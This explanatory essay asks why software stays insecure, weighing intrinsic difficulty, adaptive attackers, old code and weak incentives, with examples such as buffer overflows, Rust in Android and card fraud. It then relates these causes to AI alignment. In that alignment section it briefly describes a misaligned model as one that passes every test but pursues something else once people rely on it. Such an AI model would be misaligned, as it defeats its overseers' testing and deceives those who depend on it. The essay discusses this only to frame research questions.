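# Why software stays insecure: technical difficulty, attackers, old code and incentives, and what each implies for AI alignment

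## What would it take to explain why software stays insecure?

Software security is the work of keeping programs from doing things their owners did not permit. Programmers and governments have worked on it since the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer. The field has good theory, good tools and a great deal of money, yet intruders still get into computers through mistakes in ordinary programs. Specialists disagree about why. Some think secure software is very hard to write. Others blame attackers who adapt, old programs that nobody replaces, or makers who lose little when their products fail.

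### One unchecked length

For example, a small server program might send back whatever text it receives so that other machines can tell it is running. Each message contains a number giving the length of the text, followed by the text itself. The program reserves 64 bytes of memory for the text (a byte holds one character) and copies in as many bytes as the number specifies, without checking whether the number exceeds 64. Ordinary messages are short, so the program may work for years. Then someone sends 200 bytes of text with the number 200. The first 64 bytes fill the reserved space and the other 136 overwrite whatever was next to it. If that memory held the address of the next instruction, the sender can replace the address and take over the program.

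The missing comparison is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. The 200-byte message is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Once the maker knows of the flaw, it can write a patch, a corrected version of the program that every owner then has to install. The flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists because the maker does not know of it or has only just learned of it.

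Rejecting any number above 64, the obvious patch, is not enough. Someone can still send five characters and the number 50, and the program will send back those five characters plus 45 more from neighbouring memory, which may contain another user's password. So the program needs to check reads as well as writes.

Programmers have repeated these mistakes so often that people in the field speak of vulnerability classes, groups of flaws that share the same underlying mistake. A famous class is writing past the end of a buffer (the reserved space). The hundred-thousandth entry on the CVE list, the public register that numbers each published vulnerability, is an example. Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018) quotes this entry, which describes a flaw in the 3D graphics program Blender. A doctored video file makes a number overflow its storage, which then causes a buffer to overflow.

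Some programming languages prevent this whole class of bugs by enforcing memory safety, which means that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. C and C++ leave the checking to the programmer, while Rust enforces memory safety everywhere except in sections the programmer has explicitly marked. If the little server were written in ordinary Rust, it would stop with an error at byte 65.

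### Fifty years of finding and patching

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces this worry to time-sharing, in which many users worked on one machine at once with their data side by side in its memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told a computing conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile". He complained that several products on the market stopped a program from writing outside its area of memory but not from reading there, the same flaw as in the half-patched server above. He thought a properly designed system would cost perhaps only 10 percent more than a barely acceptable one.

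Five years later the mood had changed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a study that the US Air Force had commissioned from a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson. By MacKenzie and Pottinger's account, its findings were bleak. Whenever "tiger teams", people who attacked systems to test them, had tried to get round an existing system's controls, they had succeeded. Patching the holes they used was difficult, expensive and probably futile. The panel wanted designers to put the security functions into a small core, so that only that core had to be right.

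The practice that the panel despaired of became known as "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes analysts searching for flaws and trying to remove them, in most cases without ever finishing. Some fixes introduced new flaws, and other flaws had to stay because the system depended on them to run. The method also has a logical weakness, because finding and removing one flaw does not show how many are left. Even careful design did not solve the problem. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back on their evaluation of Multics, an operating system that had significant vulnerabilities even though they considered it more secure than its contemporaries and than the systems of 2002.

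More than half a century on, most of the industry still relies on penetrate and patch, and software flaws are still one of the main ways attackers get in. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its summary of the 2026 edition, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. That put software flaws ahead of stolen credentials, such as passwords, for the first time in the study's 19 years. The figure was 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

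The number is a share of breaches, so it can rise just because attackers steal fewer passwords. More than two thirds of breaches began some other way, and perfect software would not have stopped all of those. Verizon's press release emphasises AI, but the data come from 2025, before the latest models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) also reports that the researchers themselves blamed the rise more on organisations falling behind with their patches.

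The count of published vulnerabilities has risen even faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, up from CVE.ICU's 48,150 for all of 2025. The CVE list opened in 1999 and did not reach 100,000 entries until April 2018. Both 2026 tallies are well above the median forecast of about 59,000 from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, though its range ran to nearly 118,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026).

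Counts of reported flaws also rise when people search harder, and in 2026 they used AI tools to search much harder. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, part of the growth comes from the larger number of organisations that may now issue CVE numbers. Attackers use very few of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. Google's analysts, working from a much shorter list of exploited flaws, put the share at 0.23%, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Even so, that list had 141 entries after eight months of 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

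So a doubled count does not mean software became twice as insecure. We still need to explain why people routinely make the mistake and rely on the usual remedy, even though experts described both the mistake and the remedy's weakness around 1970.

### Four explanations

**Intrinsic difficulty** is difficulty that would remain with no attackers, no old code and ample money. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation was an early proponent of this explanation. His task force reported to the US Defense Department in 1970 that operating systems are so large that it is "impossible to exhaustively test for every conceivable set of conditions that might arise". Even a 100-byte message can take more than 10^240 different forms, far too many to try. Ordinary testing shows that a program does what it should on the inputs somebody thought of, but security requires that it do nothing it shouldn't on any input.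 *Why Good People Write Bad Code*, from the handbook *Secure Coding*, notes that a program can meet a strict specification of its functions and still contain a vulnerability.

**Adaptive attackers** study a defence and then change their method or their target. According to an essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, this possibility separates security from the rest of computer science. A bug in a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) may occasionally produce a wrong result by chance, but an attacker searches for the input that turns the bug into a break-in. On this view, defences work for a time. For example, when makers stopped programs from running code that an intruder had slipped into memory, intruders learned to assemble attacks from fragments of the program's own code.

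Some people blame **old code**. They think programmers have mostly learned from their mistakes, but old flaws survive in products that makers still sell, and owners keep using versions they should have replaced. On LWN, a news site for Linux users, rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, supported another commenter's guess that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them. If so, the flood of reports is "purging a long backlog". A forum exchange is weak authority, but this one states the view exactly and implies that the flood will end once the backlog is cleared.

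**Weak incentives** are the explanation favoured by Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) quotes him in support of a campaign to make software companies liable for damaging flaws. Schneier argues that no industry in the past 150 years has become safer without a government forcing it to. He adds that a product that comes first or is easier to use beats a better-built rival every time. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, had put the case in economic terms in 2001. The central idea is the externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. A software maker saves money by skipping a check, and its customers, or their customers, suffer the break-in.

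These camps overlap more than their labels suggest. The essay in Communications of the ACM that emphasizes attackers also complains that obsolete systems never seem to retire, and it concludes that non-technical factors dominate. It is wary of the economic explanation too, because its author knew of no evidence that spending more on security improves it. Explanations like these are easy to list, but ranking them is hard and takes some kind of experiment.

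### Taking one cause away

We can test whether a cause matters by finding a case where it is weak or absent, while the others stay as nearly the same as possible, and seeing whether insecurity falls. If it falls a long way, that cause mattered. Nobody can run this as a controlled trial on the world's software, but rough versions exist: programs written last year, programs that nobody has a motive to attack, makers who have to pay for failures and, since 2026, bug-finding at very low cost. Each explanation implies a different result in these cases.

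| If the main cause is | New code | No attacker | A liable maker | Cheap bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic difficulty | About as many flaws as old code had when new | Frequent failures by accident | Costs climb, flaws fall little | Flaws fall only so far as finding them was the hard part |
| Adaptive attackers | Safe until attackers turn to it | Ordinary care is enough | Gains fade as attackers change method | Attackers use the same tools and harm persists |
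| Old code | Far fewer flaws than old code | Failures cluster in old systems | Little change until owners replace what they run | A surge of reports, then a decline |
| Weak incentives | No better than before | Failures cluster where the maker does not pay for them | Flaws fall sharply | Makers learn of more flaws and leave many in place |

Two things can spoil the test. First, several things may change at once. A team that starts afresh in Rust gets rid of its old code and one class of vulnerability at the same time, so if its flaws then drop, the age of the code may have had nothing to do with it. Comparing new C with old C would be fairer. Second, the measure may be wrong for the column. Without an attacker there are no break-ins, whatever the state of the code, so the "no attacker" column has to cover accidental failures. Published vulnerability counts are a bad measure for the last column,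 where people are expected to find more vulnerabilities. Vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Break-ins are closer to what people care about, but they depend on the attackers' plans as well as on the software.

### Why the blame can exceed 100%

Each of the four removals could help a great deal without contradiction, because a problem can require several causes at once. A possible example is the XWEB EVO, a refrigeration controller that supermarkets keep in the back room, described in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). One of its flaws gives an intruder full control with a single request and no password. Copeland, whose brand it carries, has issued no patches for it since March 2026. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device, and its decoy machines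 recorded the first attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database.

A break-in through that box needs the programming mistake, the intruder, the ageing device and a maker that has stopped repairing it. If any one were missing, there would be no break-in and the refrigerators would stay cold. By that measure, each cause is responsible for 100% of the break-in, so the four shares add up to 400%.

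The same thing happens across many breaches. In an invented example of 100 breaches, 80 would not have happened if the owners had run current software, and 70 would not have happened if the makers had been liable. The shares add up to more than 100% because at least 50 of the breaches needed both failings. So the size of a cause's share is a poor guide to where to spend effort. If several causes are each necessary, it makes sense to attack the one that is easiest to remove.

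The test is also harder to apply when either of two causes is enough to leave a flaw in place. If the maker never writes the patch and the owner would never have installed it, making the maker liable changes nothing by itself, and neither does a more diligent owner, but correcting both failings removes the flaw. So when removing a cause has no effect, that does not rule it out, because another cause may have been sufficient.

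### What this has to do with alignment

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not test. A model is misaligned if it passes every test but works towards something else once people rely on it.

Software security looks like a discouraging precedent for AI alignment, since capable people have worked on it for half a century and the original problem remains. How discouraging it is depends on why software stayed insecure. If the main cause was intrinsic difficulty, we should expect similar trouble in alignment, because Ware's complaint about testing applies at least as well to a system that accepts any text at all. Old code should be less of a problem, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. It is unclear who the attackers would be, or whether the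 AI industry would inherit the software industry's incentives. It also matters whether the four causes were all necessary. If software stayed insecure only because all four were present, and alignment lacks one of them, the fifty-year record is weak evidence about how long alignment problems would last. But if any one of them would have been enough, alignment has the same prospects even if it shares only that one.

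## Is secure software simply too hard to build?

Even a company with ample money, no old code and no enemies would have to find out whether its new program was safe. It might try to write a checker, a second program that reads the first and reports whether it is safe, but it is a theorem that no checker can do this correctly for every program. The case for intrinsic difficulty starts from this theorem and adds that nobody can fully write down what the checker should look for, and that programs that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

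### The checker that cannot exist

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program P that runs H on P's own code, then loops for ever if H predicts that P will stop and stops if H predicts that P will loop. H would therefore be wrong about P.

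In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost anything one might want to know about what a program does. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

"Prints the password at some point" is a property of this kind. If a checker could always correctly detect it, we could use the checker to determine whether any program A stops on a given input. We would build a new program T that runs A on that input, discards anything A prints, and then prints the password. T prints the password exactly when A stops. But Turing proved that no program can determine whether A stops for every A and every input, so no such checker can exist. The same construction works for nearly any other behaviour.

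*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that the difficulty already arises in something simpler than a program, the table of permissions in an operating system. In the paper's model, the table has a row for each user and a column for each file or user. Each cell lists the rights, such as "read" or "own", that the row's user has over the column's file or user. The system changes the table through a fixed set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys users and files. The commands contain no loops or arithmetic. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not hold it before.

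Two of the commands in the paper can together cause a small leak. One lets the owner of a file give anybody the right to read it. The other, an "indirect" read, lets anyone who holds the indirect right over another user read whatever that user can read. Suppose Sam owns a file of salaries and lets Joe read it, and Ann has the indirect right over Joe. Ann can now read the salaries, although Sam never gave her the right to. With three people and one file, Sam could discover this by trying every sequence of commands. If commands can keep creating new users and files, he could never finish trying them all.

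To prove that no general method exists, Harrison and colleagues made the permission table simulate a Turing machine, Turing's simplified model of a computer. It has a long tape of cells with a symbol in each, and fixed rules for rewriting one cell and moving to its neighbour. Each cell becomes a user in the table. User 1 owns user 2, user 2 owns user 3 and so on, which keeps the cells in order. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell, and one extra right marks where the machine is and what state it is in. Each rule of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine runs off the end of the tape, a command creates another user. The right that stands for "finished" appears in the table exactly when the machine stops. A method that settled the safety question for every table would therefore also determine which machines stop.

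Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem still holds. One error concerned a restricted kind of system, and the other a second version of the safety question, which they showed is also undecidable.

The theorems rule out only a method that accepts every program (or every permission system), always finishes and is always right. They don't prove that secure software is impossible, and they no longer apply if any one of those demands is dropped. A person can still prove that a particular program is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases. In the same year, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*,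 Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a permission system whose security a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

A checker may also reject every program it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. No method can predict for every C program whether it will ever write past the end of a buffer, but a better-designed language can make that prediction unnecessary. A Rust program compares each position with the buffer's size as it runs and stops if one falls outside, so no program in the checked part of the language ever writes past the end of a buffer.

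One technical objection is that real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every state a machine can be in. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, about 10^2466, which is far too many to check. Harrison and colleagues found that the safety question for permissions also becomes decidable if no command can create anything new, but answering it probably takes exponential time.

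### Forbidding what nobody has listed

A proof about a particular program needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A complete specification is harder to write than it seems.

Suppose a website lets people reset forgotten passwords, and the specification for this feature has three lines: the user asks for a code, the site emails a six-digit code to the account's owner, and whoever types that code may choose a new password. A programmer builds this, and a colleague proves that the program meets the specification. An intruder then requests a code for somebody else's account and tries all million possibilities, which takes less than three hours at 100 tries a second. The program still meets its specification, because none of the three lines covers wrong guesses.

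So the company makes each code expire after five wrong guesses. The intruder's chance with any one account drops to 5 in a million, but an intruder with a list of 200,000 accounts can make five guesses at each and expect to get into one of them. The company could freeze an account after five wrong guesses, but then anyone could lock out another user by entering wrong codes. And if the site displays "no such account" for unknown addresses, strangers can use it to find out who its customers are. Someone has to think of each of these problems before the company can fix it.

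A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification rules out everything the owner would object to, because the owner has never listed all of those things.

Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, may show this gap most clearly. HackerNoon's *CredShields Contributes to OWASP’s 2026 Smart Contract Security Priorities* (2026), a press release from a firm that sells smart-contract security, describes incidents in 2025 in which "contracts executed as designed" and hostile conditions exposed hidden assumptions. The firm has an interest in alarming its customers, but the failures it lists, such as broken business rules and badly set permissions, are the kind one would expect.

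The specification problem is worse for some security requirements than others, though. "Never write outside the buffer" means the same thing in software for a game, a bank or a refrigerator, so language designers can specify it once for everybody, but "Show each record only to the people who should see it" has to be spelled out differently for every program.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Large programs consist of parts from many teams, and each team can check only its own. Suppose a web server has a filter and a file reader. The filter rejects any request for a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder", because visitors could use it to get out of the public folder. The file reader accepts names in the encoded form that web addresses use, where %2e stands for a dot and %2f for a slash. Both parts work as documented. But when a visitor requests "%2e%2e%2fpasswords", the filter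 finds no "../" and passes the request on. The file reader then decodes the name to "../passwords" and opens a file outside the public folder.

Tests of either part alone would miss this flaw, but once someone notices it, the fix is simply to decode before checking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly list of the mistakes behind published vulnerabilities, ranks escapes from a folder sixth.

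Other combinations can't be fixed this way. For example, a company's accounts page might show the total monthly payroll while its staff page lists arrivals and departures. Neither page alone breaks the company's rule against revealing any one person's pay. But if the total rose from 412,000 in March to 417,500 in April and the only staff change was Dana's arrival, a reader can work out that Dana earns 5,500 a month, assuming nobody got a raise. Nobody could find this leak by studying one page. To prevent it, the company would need a rule covering everything it publishes, including pages added later. With 100 sources of information, there are 4,950 pairs to check, and some leaks involve three sources.

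But some properties still hold when modules are combined. If every memory access in each of two modules stays within bounds, the same is true of the two together, because the rule applies to each access separately. Secrecy doesn't work like that, since what a reader learns from one page depends on what the reader already knows. So memory safety avoids all three difficulties: a language can enforce it without predicting anything, the rule is the same for every program, and memory-safe modules remain memory-safe when combined.

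### Android's five million lines of Rust

If that is right, it should be possible to remove memory errors, and removing them should sharply reduce vulnerabilities. Marcus Ranum, a designer of security products, wrote in ACM Queue in 2004 that buffer overflows came from the way one particular language works, and that the field already had "all the fundamental techniques we need" but wasn't using them. His example was gets(), a C function that reads a line of text into a buffer without checking the buffer's size. He had been teaching programmers to avoid it since 1994, but they kept using it. When some maintainers made the function print a warning each time it ran, other programmers circulated patches that removed the warning.

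Even so, Ranum thought it unrealistic to ask programmers to change languages. He called a 1990s attempt to impose one, Ada, "an expensive disaster". Google has since shown that he was too pessimistic, at least about new code. It introduced Rust into Android, its phone operating system, as a direct alternative to C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the platform now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million.

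The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. The Hacker News reports that it had a severity score of 8.1 and could have let an attacker run code remotely. It was in a section of Rust code marked "unsafe". Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory manager also puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control.

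About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those lines were as bad as C, they alone would have contained about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep says Google doesn't know for sure why they have far fewer. The likely reasons he gives include that Rust keeps most of its checks on even in unsafe sections and that reviewers examine these sections more closely.

Rust's safety also didn't slow Google's programmers down. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes. Google rolled back (undid after acceptance) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

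These are Google's own figures, and Google has an interest in showing that its decision was a good one. The density comparison also sets newer Rust code, whose flaws people have had less time to find, against a historical figure for C and C++. Google's developers may have chosen Rust for easier jobs, too. But these biases would have to be very large to explain the gap in density. If people had found only one in twenty of the flaws in the Rust code, the true density would be 4 per million lines, still 250 times lower than for C and C++. There is also a known mechanism behind the difference. The productivity figures are easier to doubt, because a 25% gap in review time could come from easier assignments or keener programmers. The age of the code matters less there, since Google compared changes made in the same years.

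Fully proving software correct takes far more work than changing its programming language, as the seL4 kernel shows (a kernel is the core of an operating system). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The project took about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof of this kernel and the rest for tools and methods. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving 5 million lines would take more than 6,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length, so the obstacle to full proof at that scale is the amount of labor.

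### What is left once memory errors are gone

Google's density figures count only memory errors. Rust will happily compile a program that emails every customer's invoice to every other customer.

MITRE's 2025 ranking gives an idea of how much is left. For each type of mistake, it lists how many of the year's vulnerabilities are in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA records flaws that attackers have used. The table sorts the 25 types into rough groups, and a flaw with two causes may count twice.

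| Group | Types in the top 25 | Exploited flaws | General remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 6 | 39 | A language that checks every access |
| Injection | 5 | 40 | Interfaces that keep data apart from commands |
| Access control | 5 | 16 | Refusal by default, which covers forgotten checks only |
| Everything else | 9 | 28 | Varies |

Even if every program were memory-safe, about two thirds of the exploited flaws on this list would remain. The largest group would be injection flaws, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a command for another program, and part of the text then acts as a command. For example, a visitor who types a piece of database language into the "name" box of a vulnerable website can make the database reveal its contents. Injection flaws persist where programmers don't use the general cure, which is to send the command and the visitor's text separately,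 so that the database treats the text as text whatever it contains.

Missing authorization, an access-control flaw in which a program never checks whether a user is entitled to something, rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking, just above writing past the end of a buffer. One shouldn't read much into the rise, because the two scores are close and the ranking method changed. @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) gives the scores as 13.28 and 12.68. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), MITRE stopped folding specific mistakes into broader ones, so it now ranks several types of buffer overflow separately.

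OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that ranks the risks of web applications, also found that the problem is common. It again put broken access control first, and on average 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category. According to CPO Magazine, these weaknesses include ways to bypass an access check and record numbers that a visitor can guess. Jeff Williams, who created the list, says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that the problem is common because most applications have specialised needs and everyone tries to build their own mechanisms, although standard ones exist.

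A checker has trouble here because the same code can be a flaw in one program and correct in another. Suppose a customer views her invoice at a web address ending in 1041, changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice. The program has no memory error or injection, and a shop could use the same code to show product pages in its public catalogue without anyone calling it a flaw. To detect the flaw, a checker needs a rule about who may see each invoice, and someone has to state that rule, so this is another case of the specification problem.

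### Which flaws are hard and which were only expensive

CISA blames the persistence of common software weaknesses on the culture of the organisations that write software, and denies that it is a technical problem. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue belong to "stubborn weaknesses", types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" in 2007, when MITRE defined the term as a well-documented mistake with an obvious line of attack.

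CISA is right about memory errors and injection. Each has a remedy that works for any program, and the one for memory errors has worked on a large scale in Android. But eliminating memory errors often means rewriting large bodies of C and C++, which can take years and a great deal of money, according to Help Net Security. The folder escapes also belong with the expensive flaws, since a programmer can prevent them by decoding the path before checking it and then confirming that the file is in the public folder.

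A good part of access control belongs there too. Of the 16 exploited flaws in that group, 11 are cases of missing authentication, where a program lets people use an important function without checking who they are. The supermarket refrigeration controller in the previous section, which gave full control without a password, had this flaw. If a system refuses every request unless a rule allows it, a forgotten rule locks out customers and the maker quickly hears their complaints, whereas a rule forgotten in a system that allows everything by default can go unnoticed for years.

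Three kinds of flaw remain that are intrinsically hard to prevent: rules that are present but wrong, sequences of permitted steps that add up to theft, and facts that reveal private information only when combined. More money would help, because more people would look for these flaws, but no programming language can rule them out for everyone. Formal proof doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to say what to prove, and sometimes the people in charge don't know. Suppose a couple with a joint account at an energy company separate, and one of them moves out and enters a new address. The company has to decide whether the other may see that address on the next bill. The programmer has to build something whether or not the company has decided, and a wrong choice could put someone in danger even though no tool could find a bug in the program.

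This hard part looks smaller than the theorems might suggest. On MITRE's list, memory errors, injection, path traversal and missing authentication account for 100 of the 123 exploited flaws, and all four have general remedies. But this count includes only flaws that attackers used, and attackers may prefer easy mistakes as long as they can find them.

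## Do attackers keep software insecure by adapting?

Attackers may favour memory errors and injection only because those flaws are easy to find. If so, attackers would respond to their removal by switching to flaws that are harder to find, and the number of break-ins might fall very little. People who blame adaptive attackers for insecure software expect this to happen with every defence.

### What changes when someone is looking

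Suppose a program fails only when eight bytes of a message have one particular value. Eight bytes can take about 1.8 × 10^19 values, so a server that received a million random messages a second would fail about once every 585,000 years, which is reliable by any ordinary standard. But someone who reads the code can find the value that causes the failure, send it on the first try, and then send it to every other server running the same program.

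Aviation deals mostly with random faults. The certification rules for large airliners allow a failure that would destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers meet such limits largely by duplicating equipment. If three flight computers each fail at random and independently once in 10,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. Duplication doesn't protect against an attacker if the copies run the same program, because a message that breaks one breaks all three. Hazards like weather also don't adapt to repairs, so once airlines have fixed the cause of a crash, it usually stays fixed.

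Aviation has the same problem as computing when it faces deliberate attackers, who can exploit the defences themselves. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to resist being forced open from the cabin. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain.

### A thousand hours against ten million

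Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* uses numbers to illustrate the attacker's advantage. In his example, a large product like Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to get into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

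If T is the billion hours, the chance of finding a given bug in any single hour is 1/T. The chance of missing it for t hours is then (1 − 1/T)^t, which is almost exactly exp(−t/T). The chance of having found it by then is therefore 1 − exp(−t/T).

For Paddy, t/T is one in a million. But there are a million bugs and any of them will do, so he can expect to find about one a year. For Brian, t/T is 10 million divided by a billion, or 0.01. He finds about 10,000 bugs a year, and the chance that they include Paddy's is 1%.

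Anderson's paper says that Brian has found 100,000 bugs at this point and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times what his assumptions give, and Brian would need to test for about 100 million hours a year to reach them. Anderson's conclusion still holds, because the correct figures are worse for Brian. Anderson also says that Brian finds Paddy's bug after ten years, but by then the chance is still only 9.5%, and Paddy has found about nine more bugs. To have a 90% chance of finding a particular bug that Paddy found in 1,000 hours, Brian would have to test for 2.3 billion hours, which would take him 230 years.

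The formula also explains Paddy's advantage. With N bugs, an attacker needs T/N hours on average to find one. A defender who puts in k times as many hours over the same period has a 1 − exp(−k/N) chance of finding the same bug. To reach a 63% chance, the defender therefore has to put in about N times as many hours as the attacker. Brian puts in 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, but he would need to put in a million times as many.

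Paddy doesn't adapt in this model. He never looks at what Brian has fixed, and his success doesn't depend on knowing about Brian at all. The model is therefore at least as much about the number of bugs as about attackers, and it doesn't explain why the product had a million bugs.

It is also a simplification, as Anderson acknowledges. Some bugs are much easier to find than others, so two people searching the same program find the same bug more often than the formula predicts, which helps Brian. But finding a bug protects nobody until Microsoft fixes it.

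One of the three possible ways out of this problem that Anderson considered is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, or some people to swap bugs with, to get one useful bug a year. Brian would have 100 times as many hours as the whole gang, so he would find about 100 of the 10,000 bugs that matter, and his chance of knowing theirs would still be 1%.

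A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. Anderson imagines a new compiler that eliminates all stack overflows, which are buffer overflows in the memory where a program keeps track of its current task. He supposes that these make up half of the critical bugs. Removing half the bugs only doubles the time Paddy needs, so a fix of this kind has to remove nearly all of them to stop him. Android's Rust code comes close for one class of bug, with roughly 5,000 times fewer known memory flaws per line than Google's C and C++ code. If memory errors were the only bugs, Paddy would need about 5,000 years instead of one.

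The last remedy is to make the security-critical part small enough for its owners to find the bugs in it, as the Air Force's panel wanted in 1972. If that part had 100 bugs, each as obscure as the others in the system, Paddy could expect to take 10,000 years to find his first. Anderson doubted that anyone would build such a system soon, because it would make applications harder to write and platform makers depend on application developers.

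### Getting round the defences for memory

Paddy only has to search, but many real attackers also study the defence. The clearest record of this is the series of protections against memory errors introduced since the late 1990s. The server with the 64-byte buffer is a good example to use throughout, because each protection leaves the missing length check in place and tries to stop an intruder from exploiting it.

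In the late 1990s researchers built a compiler that puts a secret number between the buffer and the address of the next instruction. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, and the program detects the change and stops. Attackers turned to flaws that let them change other data without changing the number. Software makers then marked the memory that holds data so that the processor would not run anything stored there, as Microsoft did in Windows XP in 2004. Attackers then learned to use fragments of the program's own code. This required knowing where the fragments were in memory, so makers began to load programs at random positions. Attackers then looked for a second flaw that would reveal the positions, such as the one that made the half-patched server send back 45 bytes too many. Since the mid-2010s makers have also restricted where a program may jump, and attackers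 have responded by altering the data that the program bases its decisions on.

This is strong evidence for adaptation. MITRE's 2025 figures show that none of these measures ended memory attacks. But the attacks did get harder, because an intruder who once needed one flaw now often needs several that work together.

Random positions also changed who had the resources to attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) distinguishes attacks that scale, where reaching twice as many victims takes hardly any more effort, from attacks that need work on each victim. He notes that randomisation turns scalable attacks into ones that need work on each victim. Suppose a program can be at any of 256 positions and an attacker guesses one. If he sends the same message to a million machines, it works on about 3,900 and probably crashes the program on most of the others, which would soon attract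 attention.

A memory-safe language is a different sort of defence because it removes the flaw, so attackers can't find another way to overflow the server's buffer. They can still look for code the language doesn't protect, such as the unsafe sections of a Rust program, or for another class of flaw.

### Where card fraud went

Few victims of software attacks publish their losses, so it is hard to tell whether attackers who lose one target move to another. Payment card fraud is easier to study, because banks count their losses and the defence arrived at a known time. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working copy of the card. A chip uses a secret key, which never leaves the chip, to compute a new code for each purchase. Britain moved to chip cards in the mid-2000s.

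*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019; EMV is the chip standard) reports that losses from counterfeit UK cards fell from £47.6 million in 2010 to £24.2 million in 2017. Over the same years, total card fraud rose by 55%, from £365.2 million to £566.0 million. Counterfeiters used their copied cards in countries where shops still read the magnetic stripe. In Australia, shops faced pressure to accept chips two or three years before the deadline for cash machines. Counterfeit losses rose in between because thieves used the cash machines, then fell sharply in 2017, after the machines' deadline had passed.

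The biggest problem is online fraud, where a thief needs only the card's details and the chip isn't used. The table gives later figures from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body.

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.44m | 3.20m |
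| All card fraud, losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Loss per £100 spent on cards | 8.4p | 5.7p |

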